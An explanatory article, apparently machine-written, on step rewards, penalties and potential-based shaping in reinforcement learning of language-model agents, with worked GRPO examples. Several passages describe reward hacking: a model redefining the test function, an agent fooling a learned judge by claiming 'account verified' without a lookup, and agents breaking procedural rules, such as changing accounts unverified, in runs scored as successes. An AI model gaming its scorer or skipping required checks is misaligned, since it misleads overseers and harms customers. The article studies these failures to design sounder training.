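# Rewards and penalties on intermediate steps in reinforcement learning, and what happens when the scorer can be gamed

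## Why trainers score intermediate steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. Developers use this method to train large language models to solve mathematical problems, write software and handle customer requests. They can score only the final result, or also score the steps along the way, rewarding good steps and penalising bad ones. Scoring steps can speed up learning and enforce rules that the final result does not reflect. It also gives the model more scores to exploit, especially when the scorer is itself a trained model that makes mistakes. A penalty from such a scorer may remove an unwanted action, or it may teach the model to perform the same action in a form the scorer does not penalise. Much recent research examines when each outcome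 occurs.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a language model works as a customer-service agent. It can write to customers and call two tools, one that looks up an account and one that changes it. Its instructions require it to look up an account before changing it. If a customer asks for a new delivery address and the agent changes it without the lookup, the case will often still end well, because the customer has already typed the right details.

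At each step the agent is in a *state*, which here means the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. It then takes an *action*, such as sending a message or calling a tool. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from the current state. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, from the customer's first message to the close of the case. Many papers call it an episode, a trajectory or a trace. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces every such problem to three signals between an agent and its environment: actions, states and rewards.

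The policy aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by ten steps adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce the amount a reward adds.

An *outcome reward* is a score the trainer gives once, at the end of a rollout, for whether it accomplished the task, such as 1 if the database holds the right address and 0 if it does not. A *step reward* is a positive or negative score for an intermediate step. A negative step reward is called a *step penalty*, such as −0.5 for changing an account without looking it up.

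### One score for many steps

An outcome reward doesn't show which steps earned it. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* calls the task of determining which action was responsible for a reward or punishment the credit-assignment or blame-attribution problem. The responsible action may have happened long before the reward or punishment. The problem grows with the length of the rollout. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for language models, Zhang (2026) reports that a typical agent's rollout lasts 10 to 100 turns or more and often exceeds 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then does dozens of things correctly, a failing score at the end counts equally against every step.

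The training method now most common for language models makes this very plain. *Group-relative training* samples several rollouts of the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the standard version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

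Training then makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, with no discount for distance from the end. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the formula's denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Four attempts at the address change show how this works. The standard deviations below use G as the divisor, as in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

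| Group of four rollouts | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success, three failures | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All fail, two skip the lookup and lose 0.5 | 0, −0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |

In the mixed group, training makes the actions in the successful rollout more likely and the actions in the three failures less likely. If the successful agent skipped the lookup, the skip gets the same +1.73 as everything else in that rollout, so training makes the rule-breaking more likely too.

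When all four rollouts fail, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Yet one agent may have found the right account and mistyped the postcode, while another apologised and gave up. *TRCA* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the steps of long agent tasks, points out that step scores can rank such rollouts even though their final outcomes are the same.

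In the last row, the step penalty provides a training signal in a group that would otherwise have none. The size of the penalty hardly matters here, because dividing by the standard deviation would give the same +1 and −1 if the penalty were 0.05 instead of 0.5. A penalty much smaller than the outcome reward can therefore determine the whole update when the outcome reward doesn't vary within the group.

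Adding the penalty to the rollout's total, as in the table, still penalises every step. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that keeps the step scores separate. It normalises each step's score against all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its step to the end. A bad score at step 3 then counts against steps 1 to 3 but not later steps.

### How often a group teaches nothing

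If the policy solves a task with probability p, all G rollouts in a group get the same outcome with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to choose training tasks. When the policy solves a task one time in twenty, all rollouts get the same outcome 81% of the time in a group of four and 44% of the time in a group of sixteen. Very easy tasks have the same problem, since a group that always succeeds has no spread in outcomes either.

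These cases are common in practice. When He and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, the advantages collapsed to zero in 28–45% of training batches. Across 245 training configurations, the rate of collapse early in training accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. Correlations like these somewhat overstate the harm, because a weak model fails more often and scores lower however its training method handles failures.

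Changing GRPO's advantage formula does not help much. Several variants drop the division by the standard deviation or compute the baseline differently, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) observes that any baseline computed from the group itself gives zero advantage when all the rewards are equal. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups with uniform rewards and samples new tasks until the batch is full. This keeps the update useful but requires more rollouts, and it still provides no learning signal on tasks that the policy never solves.

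Step rewards can distinguish between attempts even when all of them fail. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) compared training methods on chains of file operations that a small model seldom completed. With outcome rewards alone, 65% of training iterations contained a group of attempts that all failed and received the same reward, so that group produced no update. DAPO reduced this share to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many rollouts. Step rewards and penalties from a fixed set of rules reduced it to 8% with no extra sampling.

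The reason is a matter of variance. If a rollout's total score is R = O + βS, where O is the outcome reward, S the sum of its step scores and β their weight, then within a group

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(S) + 2β Cov(O, S).

When every rollout fails, O is constant, and the first and last terms vanish. The policy can then learn only from Var(S), so step scores help only if they differ across the rollouts in the group. Li and Shi give a case where the scores were identical. On a set of software bugs, the natural step score was the fraction of hidden tests that the program passed, and that fraction was zero in all 156 rollouts.

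A usable update does not guarantee success either. In another of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters tried to fix software bugs that were far too hard for it. Outcome rewards left its behaviour largely unchanged. With step rewards, it ran more tests and made fewer untested edits, but it still fixed essentially none of the bugs. Some of the change in behaviour was inevitable, since the step rewards gave credit for running tests.

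### Rules that the result does not reveal

Trainers score steps to speed up learning, but also to teach agents rules that usually don't affect the outcome, such as the account lookup. The company requires the lookup because the customer may have typed the wrong account number or may not own the account. In most cases, though, the address ends up correct either way, so an agent that skips the lookup usually earns the same outcome reward. Li and Shi call such rules *outcome-neutral*. Their examples include bans on phoning people outside business hours and on repeating a request that someone has just refused. They trained agents on outcome rewards alone in simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, and the agents learned to do the job but broke the rules in nearly every rollout.

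Following the same rule can improve the outcome in one task and make no difference in another. In the airline tasks that Li and Shi also studied, an agent needs the lookup result to change a booking correctly, so the outcome reward already encourages the lookup. The difficult cases are those where an agent can skip the step without lowering its outcome reward.

Evaluations of existing agents suggest that they often break rules in rollouts scored as successes. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, extracted rules from the instructions of customer-service agents and had a language model check recorded rollouts against them. Of 58 rollouts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that earned a perfect outcome score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Most of that model's violations were trivial, typically writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A few by another model,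 o4-mini, were serious. In seven instances it changed an account without verifying who the customer was. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined GPT-5 and two other models on a related benchmark and found that 27–78% of the reported successes included a violation. Their standard is strict, since a single lapse on any of six criteria disqualifies a rollout, and it covers false statements to the customer as well as forbidden actions. Both studies relied on language models to find the violations, so the figures are rough.

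A trainer could express the rule through the outcome reward by failing every rollout in which the agent skipped the lookup. But the zero would apply to the whole conversation, which brings back the credit-assignment problem. Early in training, when the policy seldom does the lookup, this approach would also produce more groups in which every rollout fails. A penalty on the step itself avoids both problems.

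### Who or what scores a step

A person can read a rollout and mark the bad steps, but people are slow and make mistakes. PRM800K is a well-known set of human judgements on steps in mathematical solutions. Trained annotators produced its labels, but according to *DeepSeekMath*, about 20% of them are wrong. The number of rollouts is a greater obstacle, since the same project sampled 64 answers to every question and no team of annotators could keep up with that for long. In practice, people mostly label a sample and use it to train an automatic scorer.

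A *rule check* is a fixed program that decides from the recorded state and action whether a step broke a rule. The check for the account lookup is easy to write, since it only has to search the record for a lookup of this account before the change. A rule check gives the same result every time, but it covers only what someone could specify in advance. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a solution that fails a required check is almost certainly bad, while one that passes every check may still be wrong. For example, an agent can pass the account lookup check by calling the tool and ignoring the result.

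To score anything vaguer, such as whether the agent understood what the lookup showed, the trainer needs a *learned judge*, meaning any trained model whose output serves as a score. This can be a process reward model (a model trained to score the separate steps of a solution), an ordinary language model prompted to give a verdict, or a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as input. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages of learned scorers: they work on new questions, need no reference answer, and can comment on each step. However, a learned judge is sometimes wrong in undocumented ways, which a policy may discover during training.

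### Reward hacking and the two errors of a judge

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not help, or that harm, what the reward was meant to measure. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, study a clear example, in which a model redefines the function that runs the tests instead of writing working code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only behaviour that raises the measured reward while lowering the true one. This would exclude an agent that makes pointless but harmless lookups to collect a bonus.

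*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the first formal treatment of the problem, calls a measured reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that if the policy can be any rule for choosing actions, including one that chooses partly at random, an imperfect measure is unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. So almost any practical reward is hackable in principle. The theorem does not establish whether training will find the hack, which depends a good deal on the scorer's errors.

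A judge can pass a bad step or answer, which is a *false accept*, or flag or fail a good one, which is a *false reject*. The literature uses "false positive" for both. Researchers who study reward checkers treat a pass as the positive result, as in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), so their false positive is a false accept. Researchers who study monitors and penalties treat an alarm as the positive result, so they use the term for a false reject.

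| Error | In the lookup example | Works that call it a "false positive" |
|---|---|---|
| False accept | The judge passes a change that the agent made without a lookup | *Checking the Checkers*; *Before the Model Learns the Bug* |
| False reject | The judge penalises an agent that did look up the account | Wong and colleagues; Li and Shi; Sharma and colleagues |

The percentages need the same care, because the papers use different denominators. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* divides the number of false accepts by the number of all wrong answers. Li and Shi report a "false-positive rate" of about 6% for one of their judges, but that figure is the share of the judge's flags that were mistaken, which corresponds to a precision of 0.94. If a judge examines 1,000 steps, of which 100 are bad, and flags all the bad ones along with 6 good ones, nearly 6% of its flags are wrong, although it has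 flagged fewer than 1% of the good steps.

A false reject penalises the agent for doing the right thing, and enough of them can discourage it from acting at all. A false accept rewards the agent when it hasn't done the task. If this happens repeatedly, the agent learns the behaviour that earned the reward, even if it has no understanding of the judge.

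## Step rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Some step rewards are meant to change which behaviour is best, such as a penalty for changing an account without the lookup. Others, such as a reward for finding the right account, are only meant to help the agent reach a result that the outcome reward already favours. *Reward shaping* means adding step rewards to an outcome reward to guide learning. Careless shaping can change the best behaviour when the trainer only wanted to speed up learning, as with a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles.

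Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this in any task. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

on top of whatever the task itself pays for that step. Here γ is the task's own discount factor. Moving to a more promising state usually earns something, and moving back costs something.

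Suppose γ = 1 and an agent starts at A, passes through B and finishes at a goal. A has potential 2, B has potential 6, and the goal has potential 0 because the episode ends there. From B, the agent can go straight to the goal or return to A once first.

| Route | Shaping on each move | Total shaping | Total from a plain bonus of 4 for each move from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → goal | +4, −6 | −2 | 4 |
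| A → B → A → B → goal | +4, −4, +4, −6 | −2 | 8 |

An agent that takes the loop collects the plain bonus twice. If the goal is worth 10 and each move subtracts 1, the direct route scores 12 with the plain bonus and the loop scores 14. Each further loop adds 2, so the agent does best by never finishing. With potentials, the direct route scores 6 and the loop scores 4, so the direct route correctly ranks higher.

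### Why the potentials cancel

For a rollout that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last states appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. The two terms have equal discounts, so they cancel, and the sum is said to *telescope*. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent did not choose where it started, so the shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that this applies to poor policies as well as optimal ones, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. For γ = 1,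 Klassen also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

The same cancellation means that shaping cannot enforce rules that don't affect the outcome. Suppose the customer-service agent's state has potential 0 before it looks up the account and 1 afterwards. The lookup earns +1, and the agent loses that 1 when the case closes. Agents that perform the lookup and agents that skip it both collect a total of 0 from shaping. Shaping might make lookups more common early in training, but the trainer needs a penalty that does not cancel to make them part of the best behaviour.

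### What the converse claims

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. When γ = 1, if a step reward is not a difference of potentials, two routes with the same start and end must collect different totals from it. One can then construct a task in which the route with the smaller total is better under the original rewards, but by less than the difference in shaping, so adding the step reward makes the worse route score higher.

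So the converse applies to a designer who knows nothing about how the task works. Bahrpeyma (2026), in a review of the theory titled *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes misread the converse as requiring every useful shaping reward to be potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a task whose structure is known.

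One method that Bahrpeyma reviews lets the trainer add any bonus, provided that the trainer subtracts all of it before the episode ends and no correction depends on later actions. Another adjusts each bonus using the learner's own value estimates, so that an action the learner estimates to be worse stays worse after the bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare, this adjustment kept the benefit of exploration bonuses where earlier corrections had lost it. The method's guarantee is weaker in practice, though, because it depends on the learner settling on a stable policy.

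Rewards that a language model writes as code usually have neither the potential-based form nor a correction. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges this about its own generated rewards. Even a one-time milestone bonus may change which rollout scores best.

### Matching the discount

The potentials cancel only if the discount γ in F is the same one that training uses to sum rewards. If training uses a different discount β, each intermediate state s_k adds βᵏ⁻¹(γ − β)Φ(s_k) to the return. Each term may be small, but their sum may be large over a long rollout.

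Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, worked out the size of the effect for small grid mazes with a limit of 324 steps. Their potential is minus the remaining distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance, so it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99 in F, an agent that stands still receives a small positive reward at every step, which grows with its distance from the goal. (Where potentials are positive, the reward for standing still is slightly negative.) These extra amounts cancel in the discounted return but not in a plain sum. In a plain sum, an agent that idles at the start until the limit collects about 3.24 in shaping rewards, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1, or roughly 2 with the task reward included.

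Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained with a discounted return, so the step rewards didn't change their optimal policy. Group-relative training of language models normally adds up a rollout's rewards without a discount. A trainer who copies γ = 0.99 from a robotics paper into F would therefore be rewarding the model for wasting time. Setting γ = 1 in F, to match the undiscounted sum, fixes this.

### Zero potential at every ending

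The remaining boundary term, γᵀΦ(s_T), has to be the same for every way an episode can end, and is usually set to zero. Suppose a length limit stops the agent at B and the trainer leaves B's potential at 6. The rollout's shaping total is then 6 − 2 = 4, which is 6 more than the −2 for a rollout that reaches the goal. If reaching the goal is worth only 1, the agent gets more reward by stopping at B and waiting for the limit.

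Group-relative training should therefore set the last state's potential to zero however the episode ended, including when the model ran out of tokens. Some other algorithms treat a cut-off as an interruption and add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. These should keep the ordinary potential at the cut-off, because the estimate already subtracts it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also keep it, and they calculate that after 324 discounted steps an error there could be at most 4% of the largest potential. With γ = 1, discounting would not shrink the error.

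The condition is easy to overlook. *PhysEDA* (2026), a learning method for electronic circuit design, includes a proof of invariance in which the shaping correction depends on the final layout, which the agent chooses. Such a correction can change which layout is best unless all finished layouts have the same potential, such as zero. Bahrpeyma adds that a learned potential will not automatically be zero at the end, so the trainer must set it to zero.

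Setting the last potential to zero can give a bad step a larger shaping reward than a good one. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, stepping into a strip of lava ends the episode with no task reward. All their potentials are negative, so ending the episode in any way earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the path, with a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava earns about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over the whole episode, the shaping total is the same whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, and lava is never the optimal choice. But early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often.

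### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change over time. If Φ_k is the version in force at step k, the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

When the agent leaves a state, the trainer must subtract the same number it added when the agent arrived. On the earlier route A → B → goal, suppose an update raises B's potential from 6 to 9 while the agent is at B. If the trainer subtracts the original 6, the total is still −2. If it subtracts 9, the total falls to −5, so any agent at B during the update loses 3 for a reason unrelated to the task.

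Two recent papers appear to disagree about whether the guarantee holds when a learned potential keeps changing during training. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, update their potential throughout training and state that the guarantee still holds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a model to predict how much longer an answer will run and suggest using it as a potential. They advise freezing it first, because the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes with the policy.

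Updating the potential during training leaves the best policy unchanged if, within each rollout, a state's potential is the same when the agent enters it as when it next leaves, the starting potential is fixed before the agent acts, the final potential is zero, and the shaping reward uses the same discount as the task. The updates can come from a person, a neural network or the policy's own value estimates. The easiest way to meet these conditions is to score a whole batch of rollouts with one version of the potential and update it only between batches. Each batch is then an ordinary fixed-potential problem with the same best policy as the original task.

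Müller and Kudenko do something close to this. Their algorithm reuses old experience, so after every update they recompute all the stored shaping rewards with the newest potential. Bahrpeyma describes this as a sequence of fixed-potential problems. If they recomputed only the potential of the state each stored step arrives in, the potentials would no longer cancel.

The conditions do not guarantee that learning will converge. Every update changes the rewards, and therefore the values the learner is trying to estimate, and no theorem ensures that a neural network will track those changes. Freezing the potential removes this difficulty. Bahrpeyma also warns against the stronger claim, which people sometimes make, that the formal result holds for the original task even when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters and changes mid-episode. In that case, the result applies to a larger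 process that includes those parameters.

### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives perhaps the clearest account of what a potential does. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

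the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Now compare two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but every entry in its table starts higher by Φ(s). When the unshaped learner calculates its error, the extra amounts contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly the shaping reward that the other learner receives. Given the same experience, the two therefore make identical updates forever.

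Their tables still differ by Φ(s), but within any one state the difference is the same for every action, so any rule that chooses by comparing the actions' values will behave identically with either table. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest value and the two most common ways of adding random exploration.

A potential is a first guess at how good each state is. The best guess is the true optimal value, which leaves the learner only a value of zero to learn in every state. Wiewiora cites results on goal-directed tasks in which guesses that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while optimistic guesses keep it polynomial if actions have predictable effects. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence between potentials and starting values is exact only for tables of values, and is just a useful analogy for neural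 networks.

### Advice about actions

A potential over states cannot directly express advice such as "look up the account now". Researchers extended the idea to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on the action too, and later tried to convert any advice whatever into such a potential. They trained a second value function so that

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The shaping reward then equals the advice, and it seems guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

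The flaw is that, after the cancellation, the sum reduces to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's own first action. The same problem recurs at every later choice. To recover the original preferences, the agent would have to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimate for each action before choosing, but once the potential has converged, this correction removes the effect of the advice entirely. Without the correction, the advice acts as an ordinary bonus and can change the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma concludes that action-dependent advice must modify how the agent selects actions and leave the reward unchanged.

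Language models partly avoid this problem because their state is the whole conversation so far. The state after an action includes that action, so Φ(s′) can include a judge's score for the latest step. The trainer must still subtract that score at the next step.

### Group-relative training cancels it completely

All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so they share the same Φ(s₀). Potential-based shaping changes each total from Rᵢ to Rᵢ − Φ(s₀). This shifts the group's average by the same amount and doesn't change the standard deviation, so every advantage is the same as it would be without shaping. *PhysEDA* reports something similar in its own training, where the baseline absorbs the starting state's potential.

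Adding potential-based shaping to a rollout's total therefore has no useful effect, including for groups in which every attempt fails. Four failed attempts still have equal scores, even if one reached B and the others never left A. The rule-based step scores that Li and Shi used on such groups helped because the totals differed between rollouts, which the potential form rules out.

Shaping affects training only if the trainer assigns credit step by step. If the trainer scores each step by the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, shaping shifts the score by −Φ(s_t), which varies along the rollout. When an agent goes from A to B and then fails, the step taken at A scores −2 and the step taken at B scores −6, so the step that wasted the more promising position gets the larger penalty. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state does not change the average direction of the update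 over many rollouts, but it makes the update less noisy if the potential is close to the real prospects of success.

The step-level version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes needs care because it normalises each step's score before adding the scores up. If the two routes from the table form a group and both succeed, their six shaping scores average −0.67. Subtracting that average adds 0.67 for every step still to come, so the longer route gains more. After division by the standard deviation, the first move of the direct route gets −0.14 and the first move of the loop gets +0.14, which favours the loop again. Adding up the shaping scores first and normalising afterwards avoids the problem.

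### Potentials from pretrained models

Someone still has to supply the potential, and several groups have recently tried to get it from existing models or proof checkers. Müller and Kudenko show a small vision-language model pairs of camera images from a simulated robot and ask which is closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers and use its output as the potential, capped at 0.9, just below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With the task reward alone, many runs never found the goal. Adding the learned potential improved results in every task they tested, although each result comes from only a handful of runs. On a button-pressing task, the model's comparisons were right just 59% of the time, but the agent still learned faster than with a hand-designed reward.

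For comparison, Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the learned score directly to the reward in the same study. This worked about as well on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. On three others it interfered with learning, which they attribute to labelling errors that created the wrong incentives.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, apply the idea to language agents. A frozen vision-language model reads the agent's history and places it on an ordered list of milestones, which they construct for each task from one successful expert run. They trained three small language models on household tasks and science experiments in simulated environments. Success rates were 3 to 8 percentage points higher than with outcome-only GRPO in all six combinations of model and task type. The largest gain was from 66.4% to 74.7%.

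These gains are not evidence for invariant shaping, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately sum the rewards with a smaller discount than the one in F. They do this so that the intermediate potentials do not cancel and each action gets credit for the progress that follows it. A failed rollout also keeps some credit for where it ended. The results suggest that a model's estimate of progress is a helpful training signal, but this way of using it gives up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged.

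Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, make a similar trade. They take step scores from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and add them to GRPO's usual advantage. They interpret this as approximating potential-based shaping, where the potential is the probability that a partial proof can still be completed. But they do not sum rewards into returns, because doing so made training unstable, and so the cancellation argument does not strictly apply. With 64 attempts per theorem, one of their models improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on one benchmark and stayed at about 19% on another.

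A step reward without the potential form can teach an agent a short-sighted policy, as a cleaner experiment shows. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) built a task in which an agent has to guess a hidden answer and can first query various tools, with a penalty for each query. The task is small enough to calculate the optimal policy exactly. Agents trained on the outcome reward came closest to that policy, and so did agents trained on a potential-shaped reward, even after Wu and colleagues perturbed its potential. Agents rewarded for the immediate progress of each query instead came closest to a short-sighted rule based only on the value of the next query.

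Wu and colleagues then varied how much later progress counted towards the current action, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The trained policies switched from the short-sighted rule to the optimal one between 0.5 and 0.7. The reward still favoured wrong actions in some of their test cases until this weight reached somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95. A moderate mismatch in the discount may therefore be tolerable in practice, at least in a small task with a hand-written scorer.

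Both the quality of the potential and its form matter. In the lava maze, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that agents learned clearly faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with the task reward alone. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, made no detectable difference. None of the 20 agents trained with a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalise retreat learned the task.

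### A gameable judge as the potential

Suppose a learned judge scores the customer-service conversation, and the agent finds that writing "account verified" without doing a lookup raises the score from 2 to 6. If the trainer rewards increases in the score directly, the agent keeps the 4 it gained. If the trainer instead uses the score as a potential, the agent gains 4 now and loses 6 when the case closes, for a total of −2. An honest agent whose score stayed at 2 loses 2 at the close and ends up with the same total, so fooling the judge gains the agent nothing.

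Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the step rewards don't change which behaviour is optimal. If the outcome reward comes from a judge that the agent can fool, the highest-scoring behaviour is already wrong, and shaping preserves it. The guarantee also fails if the trainer breaks one of its conditions, for example by letting a rollout that hits the length limit keep its last potential.

Even when everything is set up correctly, the theorem applies to the best policy, not to the policy that a training run of limited length will find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the task. In the example above, the gain of 4 arrives at once and the loss comes many steps later, so a learner that gives most weight to immediate rewards may repeat the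 trick for a long time before the loss discourages it. The problem is worse for a policy that never succeeds at the task, because it receives no outcome reward to correct the judge's mistakes.

Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a labeller of known accuracy and trained a simulated robot to open a door, with 20 runs at each accuracy level. When every label was wrong, the potential encouraged the robot to stay away from the goal. These runs did worse than the plain task reward at first but eventually overtook it, possibly because even misguided shaping made the robot explore more. However, the robot could still find the door by chance, and a language model may not have that opportunity on a task it almost never solves.

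An accurate potential can also hinder learning. In another maze, where Khabibullaev and Dandekar had narrowed the agents' field of view, some agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Shifting the potential so that standing still earned a small penalty instead of a small reward did not fix the problem.

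## Writing bonuses and penalties by hand

Suppose the customer-service agent loses 0.02 for every message or tool call, to keep conversations short, and gains 1 for a correct address at the end. An agent that looks up the account and finishes in five steps scores 0.90, while one that skips the lookup and finishes in four scores 0.92. Skipping the lookup now earns the higher score, even though the company wants to stop it.

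A potential-based term cannot stop the agent from taking the shortcut, because such terms don't change how policies rank. Any step reward that makes the shortcut rank below the intended behavior must fall outside the class that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe.

With a penalty of 0.5 for the unverified change, the shortcut scores 0.42, and the agent does better with the lookup. But the theorem doesn't cover this penalty, so a mistake in it changes the task, whereas a mistake in a potential can slow learning but leaves the task unchanged. If the check recognises lookups by account number but misses lookups by email address, it penalises agents for valid lookups, and the best policy under that reward avoids email lookups. The penalty works only if the rule is right and the check applies it correctly, so a trainer should first consider whether something other than a penalty would work.

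### Blocking the action or failing the rollout

A program that can tell from the record that the next action would break a rule can usually stop the action too. For example, the tool that changes accounts could return an error unless the record contains a lookup. Designers then don't have to choose the size of a penalty, no unverified change reaches a real customer during training, and the block keeps working after training ends. An agent that skips the lookup also can't change the address, so it fails the task, and the outcome reward begins to favour the lookup. For an action that is easy to recognise and very harmful, such as deleting a live database, blocking is better than a penalty.

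Blocking an action works less well in other cases. If blocked attempts carry no penalty, an agent may learn to try the change first and look up the account only after an error. If the agent were later connected to a tool without the block, it would make the unverified change. Many rules also cover actions that a simple test can't intercept, such as promising a refund that the company doesn't offer.

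A block can also leave the agent stuck. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write did nothing, although the tool reported success. The agent never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule, and every training method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. With a single scripted demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new task of the same kind. Li and Shi deliberately designed the block to give no error message. A message naming the missing step would probably be easier to learn from, but they did not test one. They also did not compare penalties with blocking.

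The trainer could instead set the outcome reward to zero for any rollout that breaks the rule. Breaking the rule, failing at the task and doing nothing then all score 0, so the agent gains nothing by giving up. The drawback is that more groups contain only zero scores, and early in training there can be many of them. If a policy solves the task 20% of the time and, independently, follows the rule 5% of the time, it does both only 1% of the time. With groups of eight rollouts, the share of groups in which every score is zero rises from 17% to 92%. Also, once an agent has broken the rule, its score can't fall further, so training does nothing to discourage more breaches in the same rollout. This method makes more sense late in training, when the policy already follows the rule most of the time.

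### Bonuses that agents can collect forever

Hand-written step rewards have often gone wrong over the years, and most of the famous cases involve bonuses that designers meant only as encouragement.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and gave no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and no penalty on the way back.

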